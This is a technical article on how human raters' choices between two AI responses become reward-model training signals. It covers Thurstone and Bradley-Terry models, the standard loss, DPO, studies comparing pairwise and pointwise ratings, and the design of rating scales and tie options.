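# Pairwise comparison of AI responses by human raters, from rating scales to training signals

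## How choices between two responses become scores

Developers of large language models use pairwise comparison to turn human opinions about text into training data. A human rater reads a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and two responses to it, then picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these picks to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a single response and returns a number that represents the response's quality. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training by trial and reward, then adjusts the policy, the language model that will answer users, so that its responses earn higher numbers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

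*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. It fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on the example answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts, and trained a reward model on the rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 further prompts with no human labels, so the reward model supplied all the quality scores in that step. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

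*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO scores a response by dividing its probability under the policy in training by its probability under the starting model, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant.

Either way, the developer needs a rule that links a choice between two things to the difference between their scores. Psychologists and statisticians worked out that rule long before language models existed.

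### Thurstone's noisy scale

In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a way to measure qualities for which no ruler exists, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He began from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same observer, comparing the same two specimens on different occasions, gives different answers, and Thurstone concluded that the perceived quality of an item fluctuates. Each item has a typical value S on a psychological scale and a spread s of perceived values around it, and Thurstone spaced the scale so that these values follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. At each comparison the observer in effect draws one value for each item and names the item with the higher draw. When the typical values lie close together the draws often come out in reverse order, and when they lie far apart they seldom do. The proportion of choices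 therefore measures distance:

S_A − S_B = z × √(s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve with the observed proportion of choices for A below it, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgement. r is positive when a generous mood raises both specimens at once, and negative when contrast with a fine specimen makes the other look worse. With a separate r for every pair, there are always more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone listed five cases with different simplifications. The simplest, Case V, sets r to zero and gives every item the same spread, which becomes the unit of measurement. The equation then reduces to S_A − S_B = √2 × z.

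Thurstone's law applies primarily to one observer who judges each pair many times. Extending it to a group in which each person judges once requires a further assumption. Thurstone thought this extension was safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Data for language models mostly come from groups, so this condition matters much more now than it did for handwriting.

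### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a different-looking model in 1952. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recounts, they gave each item a positive "worth" and postulated that an item's chance of selection is its share of the two worths together. An item of worth 3 beats an item of worth 1 three times in four. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the same formula first, in 1929, for chess competition. If the worth is the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, the formula becomes

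P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

The formula also follows from Thurstone's picture with another kind of noise. Let the perceived quality of each response be its score plus an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Suppose A's perceived quality comes out at t. B's falls below it with probability exp(−e^(r_B − t)). Multiplying by the density of A's perceived quality at t, which is e^(r_A − t)·exp(−e^(r_A − t)), and integrating over all t gives

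P(A preferred to B) = ∫ e^(r_A − t) · exp(−(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))·e^(−t)) dt

Substituting w = e^(−t) gives the integral ∫₀^∞ e^(r_A)·exp(−(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))·w) dw, which equals e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spelled out one interpretation of the noise in rater data. Each response has a single true utility, a randomly chosen rater adds a personal bias to each of the two, and the rater always picks the response with the higher sum. Gumbel-distributed biases give the Bradley–Terry model, and normally distributed biases give Thurstone's. A three-to-one vote then reflects differences between people, whereas in Thurstone's original interpretation it reflects inconsistency within each person. A single round of votes cannot distinguish the two interpretations because both produce the same vote.

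If three of four raters choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Under Thurstone's Case V, z is 0.674 and the difference is about 0.95 standard deviations of one item's noise. Much of the discrepancy comes from the different units. Standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the Bradley–Terry difference is about 0.86 in Thurstone's unit.

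| Share of raters choosing A | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone Case V gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value |

Bradley reported that the two models gave very similar results, and likened the choice between them to the choice between logit and probit curves in biological testing. The small number of raters is a more serious weakness in the example than the choice of model. With four raters split three to one, changing a single vote would make the estimated gap either zero (at 2–2) or infinite (at 4–0).

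### The standard reward-model loss

In a taste test each product has its own score, and the statistician estimates it from dozens of comparisons. A reward model instead computes the score r(x, y) from the text of the prompt x and the response y, usually with a language model whose last layer puts out a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry form as the canonical one. Training looks for the network parameters that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

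L = −(1/N) × Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

over N pairs, where y_w is the response that the rater preferred and y_l the other one. A pair with equal scores contributes ln 2, about 0.69. If the winner leads by 1.10 the contribution falls to 0.29, and if it trails by 1.10 the contribution rises to 1.39. The force with which a pair widens its own gap during training is 1 − σ(gap), so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap has little further effect, while a pair in the wrong order has a lot.

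If the three-to-one vote is entered as four separate rows, their total loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores is ln 3. If it is entered as one row that names A the winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only the other data and the limits of the network keep the gap from growing further. Either way, the formula uses only which response was preferred, so "slightly better" and "much better" produce identical rows unless the developer changes the loss to include preference strength.

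Classical theory gives little reason to expect this to work with so few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast such data with a public leaderboard that compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward-model data typically contain only N/2, because each response appears in just one pair. A reward model can still work because it gives similar scores to responses with similar features, so it can use evidence about one response to score others, much as an analyst might rate a new football team from its players. Sun and colleagues proved that the preference probabilities predicted by a network of this kind approach the true ones as data accumulate. Their theorem covers a simple network on top of a fixed numerical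 representation of the text and assumes smoothness conditions on the true reward, so it does not directly extend to a fully trained language model.

### How the method reached AI training

Methods for training today's language models descend from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked in which one better things happened. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the researchers applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the clips' total scores. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. With 700 answers per task, the agents performed nearly as well on most of the simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged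 robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed, using about 900 answers collected in under an hour.

The contractors could also decline to pick a winner, and they had two ways of doing it. The instructions told them to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they did not understand what was going on. Christiano and colleagues stored each answer as two weights, μ(1) and μ(2), that add up to one, and used the loss

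−Σ [ μ(1)·log P(1 preferred to 2) + μ(2)·log P(2 preferred to 1) ]

A clear choice put all the weight on the preferred clip. A tie put half the weight on each clip, so the reward model's loss was smallest when it gave both clips the same score. The researchers left "can't tell" answers out of the training data.

The researchers also changed how the formula treats rater error. The plain formula predicts that errors approach zero as the gap between two clips' scores grows, but human raters make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. So the researchers assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random. Under that assumption, no predicted probability can exceed 95 percent, and a three-to-one vote implies a gap of ln 3.5, about 1.25, instead of ln 3, about 1.10.

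Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) later extended the approach to text, using it for continuing passages in a given style and for summarising. The InstructGPT project then applied their method to a wide range of instructions.

### Assumptions behind the scores

The Bradley–Terry model places all responses to a prompt on one scale shared by every rater. Bradley gives a small example where this fails. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets and made 15 comparisons each. The first judge chose the first diet once and the other two seven times each; the second judge chose the first diet seven times, the second five times and the third three times. The pooled totals are 8, 12 and 10, which reflect neither judge's preferences. A test on these totals finds no significant difference between the diets (a chi-square statistic of 1.07, where the threshold for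 significance is 5.99), but a test for disagreement between the judges gives about 8.5, which exceeds the same threshold.

The noise must also be the same for every item. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example where it isn't. Three specimens have different spreads, and the distance from the first to the second differs from the distance from the second to the third, yet in both comparisons 71 percent of judgements favour the better specimen. A formula that assumes fixed noise would calculate the same distance for both pairs. With language models, this problem is likely to arise when raters find a pair hard to assess, such as two long technical answers. Their votes may split almost evenly because they are guessing, and the formula will then give two quite different answers similar scores.

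The model requires more than a consistent order across pairs. If 75 percent of raters prefer A to B and 75 percent prefer B to C, the two gaps of ln 3 add up, and the model predicts that 90 percent prefer A to C (Case V predicts 91). An observed share of 70 percent would preserve the order A, B, C but still contradict the model. *CurmElo*, a work on rankings from forced choices, lists weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity, the terms used in the literature on choice for such degrees of consistency. The weak form requires only that a majority prefer A to C, while the strong form requires that majority to be at least as large as the larger of the other two.

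Even the weak form can fail when every single rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose three raters rank three responses as follows:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two of three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can place A above B, B above C and C above A. Each response wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although the raters split two to one on each.

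Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, exact ties aside, a scoring rule can reproduce all majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. This holds for any scoring rule, logistic or not. How often cycles occur is less clear. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6 percent of the possible mixtures of opinion over three responses produced one. They also proved that with three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. This proof assumes that raters' rankings are drawn at random from a model in which no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest. A cycle among many responses of similar quality may not matter much.

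Sources disagree about how often real preferences violate transitivity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset and the reward models trained on it, calls human preferences "often intransitive" and uses a data pipeline meant to find cycles and near ties before they dominate training. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses in which violations were relatively scarce. In long experience with food and consumer tests, Bradley usually found that the model fitted well. In one test of four variants of a product, with 372 choices, tasters preferred the first variant to the second 28 times in 140. The fitted model predicted about 24, and the overall check gave no reason to doubt the model. Such a check requires comparing the same items repeatedly in different pairings. With only two responses per prompt, a cycle cannot appear in the data,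 so the absence of cycles there doesn't show whether raters' preferences contain them.

### What score differences leave undetermined

Even when every assumption holds, comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to both scores in a pair doesn't change the predicted probability. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. DPO relies on this because the one term in its derivation that would be impractical to compute depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

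The winner may therefore still be a bad response. Suppose two answers to a medical question both recommend a dangerous dose, and three of four raters pick the one with the smaller overdose. Scores of 5.0 and 3.9 fit that vote, and so do −5.0 and −6.1. The record of the comparison doesn't show that both answers should have been thrown out.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, which depends only on how those responses score relative to each other. Such shifts do matter when someone uses a score on its own, for instance to discard every response below some threshold or to compare quality between prompts. Developers set the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the answers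 written by their contractors averaged zero, which gives the zero a rough meaning.

The unit of the scale comes from the assumed noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model determines scores up to an added constant only because it holds the noise fixed. If a reward model also learns a variance for each response, comparisons no longer determine the unit either. To fix this, they add judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds, which sort responses into something like good, normal and bad. They proved that these judgements are enough to recover both the zero point and the unit.

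## Comparing two responses or scoring each one separately

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a developer who wants to know whether a response is good has to ask raters a different question. One alternative is a pointwise rating, where the rater reads one response and gives it a number, say from 1 to 5. Developers have used both kinds of question and several formats in between. The choice would matter little if raters gave the same verdict either way, and several studies have tested whether they do by collecting both kinds of judgement on the same material.

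### Formats for collecting judgements

The smallest task is a choice between two responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, instead showed raters four responses and asked for the best one. A rater has to read an article before judging its summaries, and with four summaries on the screen that reading serves for more than one comparison. The loss for such a choice extends the Bradley–Terry formula:

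L = −log( e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)) )

where b is the response that the rater picked. With two responses it becomes the standard reward-model loss. If one response has a worth of 3 and the other three have a worth of 1 each, the first should win 3 times in 6, although it would beat any single rival 3 times in 4.

The formula assumes that a new option takes votes from the others in proportion to their worth, which fails when two responses are nearly identical. Suppose raters split evenly between a short answer and a long one, and someone adds a second long answer nearly identical to the first. Raters who like long answers now split their votes between the two, so the shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent. The formula, when fitted to those votes, gives the short answer twice the worth of either long one, although half the raters still prefer a long answer. Ziegler and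 colleagues drew their training responses from a single model and noted that similar outputs played a large role in the data.

InstructGPT's raters ranked several responses to each prompt. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) report in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that the developers turned the judgements on K responses into K(K−1)/2 comparisons, one for each possible pair, and that the raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

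| Task with four responses | What the rater supplies | Pairs whose direction it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two of them | one choice | 1 |
| Pick the best | one choice | 3 |
| Rank all four | one ranking | 6 |
| Score each alone | four scores | 6, minus any ties |

Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but these carry far less information than 36 separate judgements. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, or about 18.5 bits, whereas 36 free two-way choices could carry 36 bits. Once the rater has put A above B and B above C, the position of A above C follows automatically. A ranking therefore cannot record a cycle, even if the rater would have produced one in separate comparisons. A rater who misreads one response and puts it at the wrong end of the list also gets all eight of its comparisons wrong through that one mistake.

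In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) made up to 15 pairs from every six ratings by one person. Their reward model began to overfit, that is, to learn quirks of the training data, before it had gone through the pairs once. The researchers attributed this to the many pairs that shared a response, which meant the model had trained on most of the responses several times before it had gone through every pair.

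### Arguments for each format

The main argument for comparison is that raters don't have to agree on what each score means. A lenient rater might give the first of two responses a 5 and the second a 4, while a strict rater gives them a 3 and a 2. Both prefer the first response. But if the strict rater scores only the first and the lenient rater scores only the second, the worse response gets the higher score, 4 to 3.

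*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much raters' standards can differ in practice. Fifteen experts scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10 percent of the time, while another did so 81 percent of the time. These differences arose even though the experts had studied reference paintings for each score level beforehand and could look at them again throughout.

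Scores can also be hard to give. In early experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and tests on synthetic tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a poem about roses and a lake in Shakespearean style. Few people know what a 5 out of 7 would look like for such a poem, but most could say which of two they liked more.

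One argument for scoring is that a low score marks a response as bad even when the other response is worse, which is information that a comparison leaves out. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects reward models. A model trained to predict helpfulness scores from 0 to 4 gives numbers with a fixed meaning (4 is "perfectly helpful"), so a developer can use it to discard every response below a threshold. The paper's best comparison-trained model gave rewards between −33.5 and about 2.7 on a standard test set, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

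Scoring also takes less work when there are many items, because each score can be used in any number of pairs. Fifty paintings require 50 scores but form 1,225 pairs. Zhao and colleagues had the experts compare only half of the pairs, and the comparisons still took about 108 expert-hours, while the scores took 7. This advantage largely disappears in ordinary reward-model data with two responses per prompt, because the rater has to read both responses whether giving one comparison or two scores.

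### Studies that collected both

Bansal and colleagues had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. They collected scores from 1 to 7 and, independently, comparisons in which the rater could answer "equal". They then converted the scores into verdicts: the higher score wins, and identical scores count as equal. For 500 pairs judged by people, the two sets of verdicts lined up as follows (percent of all pairs):

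| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First scored higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Second scored higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The verdicts match for the 40.6 percent of pairs on the diagonal and conflict for the other 59.4 percent. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, 58 percent of 42,000 pairs conflicted. In most of the human conflicts, one response won in one format and the two were rated "equal" in the other. Reversals make up 14.2 percent of all pairs, or about a third of the 41.5 percent in which raters picked a winner in both formats. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would have matched about 33 percent of the time, so 40.6 percent is not much better than chance.

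The format may not explain all of this, because raters are inconsistent within a format too. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth rater's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was only about 63 percent, even with half credit when just one of the two verdicts was "equal". To separate the effect of the format from ordinary noise, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question twice in one format, as well as in both formats.

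Dsouza and Kovatchev came closer to this by keeping the raters fixed. Thirty-three graduate students judged 720 prompts from Anthropic's public preference data, each with two responses. Every student scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and compared the same responses in pairs at a different time and in a different order. A student's two verdicts matched in 60 percent of cases and were reversed in 12 percent. The 40 percent conflict rate is much lower than the 59 percent Bansal and colleagues found, but the share of reversals is nearly the same, so most of the difference between the studies comes from ties.

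In the same data, two students who compared the same pair gave the same verdict 59 percent of the time. So one student's verdicts in the two formats differed about as often as two students' verdicts on the same comparison. Agreement between raters was similar in the two formats, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common belief that comparisons yield better data. They also found that the items on which students strongly disagreed in one format overlapped by only about a quarter with those in the other. With only two students per item, chance would produce some of that mismatch. The instructions were also deliberately general, so "quality" may have meant different things to a student on different days.

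The painting study favours comparison more clearly. Zhao and colleagues took 150 paintings in three categories and had five experts per category judge five aspects of each painting, such as composition and brush technique. The experts gave all their scores first, rested for two days, and then made the comparisons. The researchers converted each expert's comparisons into a ranking with the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players. The correlation between an expert's ranking and the group's consensus ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for scores. The ranges overlap considerably, but the experts agreed more closely when comparing than when scoring in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect.

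Part of that advantage comes from repetition. For each aspect, a painting's place in an expert's comparison ranking was based on about 24 comparisons, while its place in the score ranking was based on a single score, so errors in the comparisons had more chance to cancel out. To remove this effect, the researchers converted the scores into verdicts on the same pairs and measured agreement on each pair. All five experts agreed on 42.4 percent of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 28.7 percent when the verdicts came from scores. Practice may still have helped the direct comparisons, since the experts had already studied every painting before they compared any. Comparison probably has a modest advantage, at least for trained judges of a visual art. A reward model that learns from only one comparison per response doesn't get the added benefit of repetition.

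The study also adds to the mixed evidence on transitivity. Depending on the expert, between 0.1 and 4.5 percent of triples of paintings violated transitivity, which is low for such subjective judgements. The study also shows how scores can supply the zero point and unit that comparisons lack. For each aspect, the researchers anchored the comparison-based ranking to the 1-to-5 scale using up to six paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. They computed the final scores with two statistical methods, whose results differed by 0.16 points on average with the anchors and 0.28 without them.

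In a single sitting, Wang and colleagues had raters score two responses on helpfulness and four other qualities, then choose the better one and state how much better it was. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a correlation of only 0.55 between the same quantities. The higher figure does not show that the formats are interchangeable, because raters who have just given a 4 and a 2 will naturally prefer the 4, and because Wang and colleagues averaged several raters' answers, which removes noise.

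Even in this setting, comparison picked up differences that the scores missed. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5 percent showed a consistent preference for one response. Two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is a little clearer than the other. But some of these preferences may come from the rating rules. Raters had to choose a winner unless both responses were invalid, and their guidelines told them to prefer the shorter response if everything else was tied. Raters who followed that rule would choose the same response even in pairs they considered equally good.

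These differences also affect the evaluation of finished models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. Human judges compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. Without a reward model, Alpaca-7B won 33.9 percent of the time. The score-trained reward model raised this to 39.2 percent and the comparison-trained one to 45.1 percent. When human judges instead scored each response alone, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points respectively, so the advantage of comparison training disappeared. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how much the format helped.

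### Pairs derived from scores

A developer who already has scores can turn them into pairs by calling the higher-scored response the winner. The widely used UltraFeedback dataset contains GPT-4's scores for four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues describe how other researchers converted it to pairs, with the highest average score deciding the winner and a random one of the other three responses as the loser. The conversion is safest when both scores come from the same rater, because that rater's leniency or strictness affects both scores and cancels out in the difference.

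Bakker and colleagues used this within-rater approach. They trained a model to write statements that a group with mixed political opinions could accept. Each participant rated six statements twice on a seven-point scale of agreement, and the researchers dropped about a third of the participants because their two ratings differed too much. They formed all possible pairs from the remaining ratings and discarded those that differed by one point or less, so rating one statement "agree" and another "strongly agree" did not count as a preference.

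Discarding pairs with one-point differences as well as exact ties led to faster training and better predictions than discarding only the ties, even on test data that still included the one-point differences. This is probably because one person's scores for the same response can easily vary by a point, so the wrong response was marked as better in many of those pairs. The reward model could still learn to rank close responses, because what it learns from clear cases also applies to close ones.

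Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on pairs derived from helpfulness scores produced a worse reward model than training on direct comparisons of the same responses. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better response, the model trained on derived pairs scored 92.9 and the one trained on direct comparisons scored 93.7. But both started from a model that was already trained to predict the helpfulness scores and scored 93.0 by itself, so the derived pairs could add little new information. The researchers also used RewardBench results to choose settings and checkpoints, which makes the 0.8-point gap harder to interpret.

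Their test with DPO avoids the first problem because both versions started from the same ordinary chat model. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the version trained on direct comparisons scored 40.4 and the version trained on derived pairs scored 32.6. The starting model scored 38.1, so the derived pairs made it worse. On a second benchmark, Arena Hard, the version trained on direct comparisons also scored higher, 52.8 to 47.7, but the starting model beat both with 55.7.

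The two teams' findings are compatible. Bakker and colleagues compared a strict way of deriving pairs from scores with a looser one and never collected direct comparisons, so their result doesn't show whether derived pairs or direct comparisons are better. Their filter would also do harm on some datasets. In Wang and colleagues' data, 58 percent of slight preferences coincided with a one-point score difference, so a filter that drops such differences would remove most of the slight preferences from the training set.

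Scores work much better when the reward model learns to predict them directly than when they are converted into comparisons. Converting a 4 and a 1 into "first is better" discards the size of the gap and the level of each response. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained only to predict helpfulness scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench, while the best model trained from scratch on comparisons reached 92.7. The researchers concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the raters recorded. They got their strongest results by training on scores first and then on comparisons.

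### Which responses to pair

Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often close in quality, so the label depends heavily on chance. Labels also become outdated as training changes the policy, because it produces responses unlike those the raters saw and the reward model has to score unfamiliar text. Ziegler and colleagues tried to address this by continuing to collect judgements on responses from the current policy. For summaries, raters preferred the resulting model over one trained only on the original model's responses for 64 percent of forum posts and 65 percent of news articles. For short continuations in a given style, which needed only about 5,000 judgements, fresh responses made no difference. The researchers warned that results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

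Sun and colleagues went further and proposed letting raters compare responses to different prompts. They assume that a rater is more likely to label a pair correctly when the true gap in quality is larger. In one of their worked cases, the quality of responses to a single prompt follows a normal distribution, and raters label about 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality also varies between prompts by as much as quality varies within a prompt, pairing across prompts doubles the variance of the gap and raises the share of correct labels to about 72.5 percent. They also proved that pairing across prompts never lowers average accuracy under fairly general conditions on the distribution of quality and on how accuracy grows with the gap.

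They then trained reward models on 40,000 simulated judgements each, for six language models and two datasets, and found that pairs from different prompts gave better results. The benefit was larger when the same-prompt responses were closer in quality. When they took ten responses per prompt and paired the two middle ones, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and pairing across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best with the worst, the advantage shrank. Randomly drawn pairs, which are what developers usually have, were nearly as close in quality as the middle ones.

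The "raters" in these experiments were existing reward models with added noise, not people, and a reward model already places every response to every prompt on one scale. A person choosing between a decent recipe and a slightly flawed proof has no such scale and must judge how good each response is for its own prompt. That requires the shared standard that comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. The person also has to read two prompts instead of one. The simulations cannot show whether human labels would be more accurate under these conditions, and that question remains open.

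Another drawback is that even accurate cross-prompt labels partly reflect which prompt was easier to answer well. A developer who uses a reward model to choose among responses to one prompt needs only the order of those responses. Standard DPO could not use cross-prompt pairs, because its prompt-only term would no longer cancel out. But these pairs link otherwise unconnected responses, so they could help put different prompts on a common scale.

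Wide gaps also have a drawback in any kind of pairing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one rater's answer gives p(1 − p) of statistical information about the size of the gap, where p is the probability of preferring the first response. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when 99 percent of raters would agree, so an obvious pair gives a reliable label but little information about how far apart the responses are. Sun and colleagues similarly warn, based on their theory, that estimated gaps become unstable as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, and they advise comparing responses relatively close in reward. A developer who pairs only the best and worst responses will have few wrong labels, but also few examples of the close comparisons that a reward model has to make once most of the policy's responses are good.

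## The steps on the scale, ties and refusals to choose

The design of the answer scale matters most when two responses are close in quality. Raters will pick a clear winner on any scale, but if two responses seem almost equal, they will call a tie if the scale has one, and otherwise choose the weakest preference or guess. Developers use quite different scales, and many train on only part of the information their raters record.

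### Scales in use

Lambert's RLHF course traces graded comparison, in *Lecture 8*, to the survey format of the psychologist Rensis Likert (1932), in which people answer on a range from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". For a pair of responses, the range runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a neutral point. In 2022, Anthropic's raters used an eight-step scale with no neutral point, so every answer favored one response.

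Meta used four steps in each direction for Llama 2, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". For Llama 3, Meta ran DPO only on pairs with a "better" or "significantly better" response and discarded pairs of similar ones, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset (Wang and colleagues) has three steps in each direction, numbered from −3 to +3 without a zero. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses the same scale and has over 40,000 pairs. *Command A* (2025) describes a five-step scale, including a tie, that Cohere used to test its finished model against competitors.

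Papers from 2026 also differ in whether raters can decline to pick a winner. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with stored facts about them and one without, and could answer "about the same". For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters had to choose between two research reports after reading both in full. They also wrote down their main reason, which the researchers used only for quality control. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit of model answers in which raters could choose either response, "tie", or "both bad / cannot judge".

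| Judgements | Steps in each direction | Ties and other ways out | What training used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | one | "tie"; "can't tell" | direction; ties as half a win for each clip |
| Anthropic, 2022 | four | none | direction |
| Llama 2 | significantly better, better, slightly better, negligibly better | none | strength, as margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 |
| Llama 3 | include "significantly better" and "better" | Meta discarded similar pairs | for DPO, only those two steps |
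| HelpSteer2- and HelpSteer3-Preference | much better, better, slightly better | "neither response is valid" | direction alone or with strength, depending on the loss |
| Cohere, final evaluation | much better, slightly better | "tie" | nothing; win rates only |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | much better, slightly better | "about the same" | direction of "much better" answers |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | one | none | direction |
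| *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* | one | "tie"; "both bad / cannot judge" | nothing; audit only |

The same label covers different degrees of preference on different scales. "Slightly better" is the weakest step on Nvidia's scale, so raters also have to use it when they see almost no difference between two responses. Llama 2's raters could choose "negligibly better" for such a pair, and Cohere's could choose a tie. A developer who pools datasets and treats every "slightly better" alike mixes judgements of different strength.

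Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the judgements to a chosen and a rejected response before training. The gain from keeping the strength of preference can be small. When *ResponseRank* (2025) added raters' stated strength to Bradley–Terry training, the score on RewardBench rose by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Finer steps may still help raters. Cohere merged "much better" and "slightly better" when it calculated win rates, and found that using all five points did not change the ranking of models but helped raters gain confidence in their answers. That confidence does not show that the answers were more accurate. A stable ranking over some 800 prompts is also weak evidence about individual pairs, because differences in strength can average out over a test set and still affect a reward model that learns from each pair.

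### Forcing a choice

Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look more closely at small differences. They cite Anthropic's data and Llama 2 as precedents. Their own data give the decision some support, since raters often showed a consistent preference between responses with equal helpfulness scores.

Zhao and colleagues let experts call two paintings equal, and the share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7 percent across experts. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus, and the researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But some experts may have been less able to see differences between the paintings, and so both tied more often and ranked less accurately. If so, removing the tie option would not have improved their judgment.

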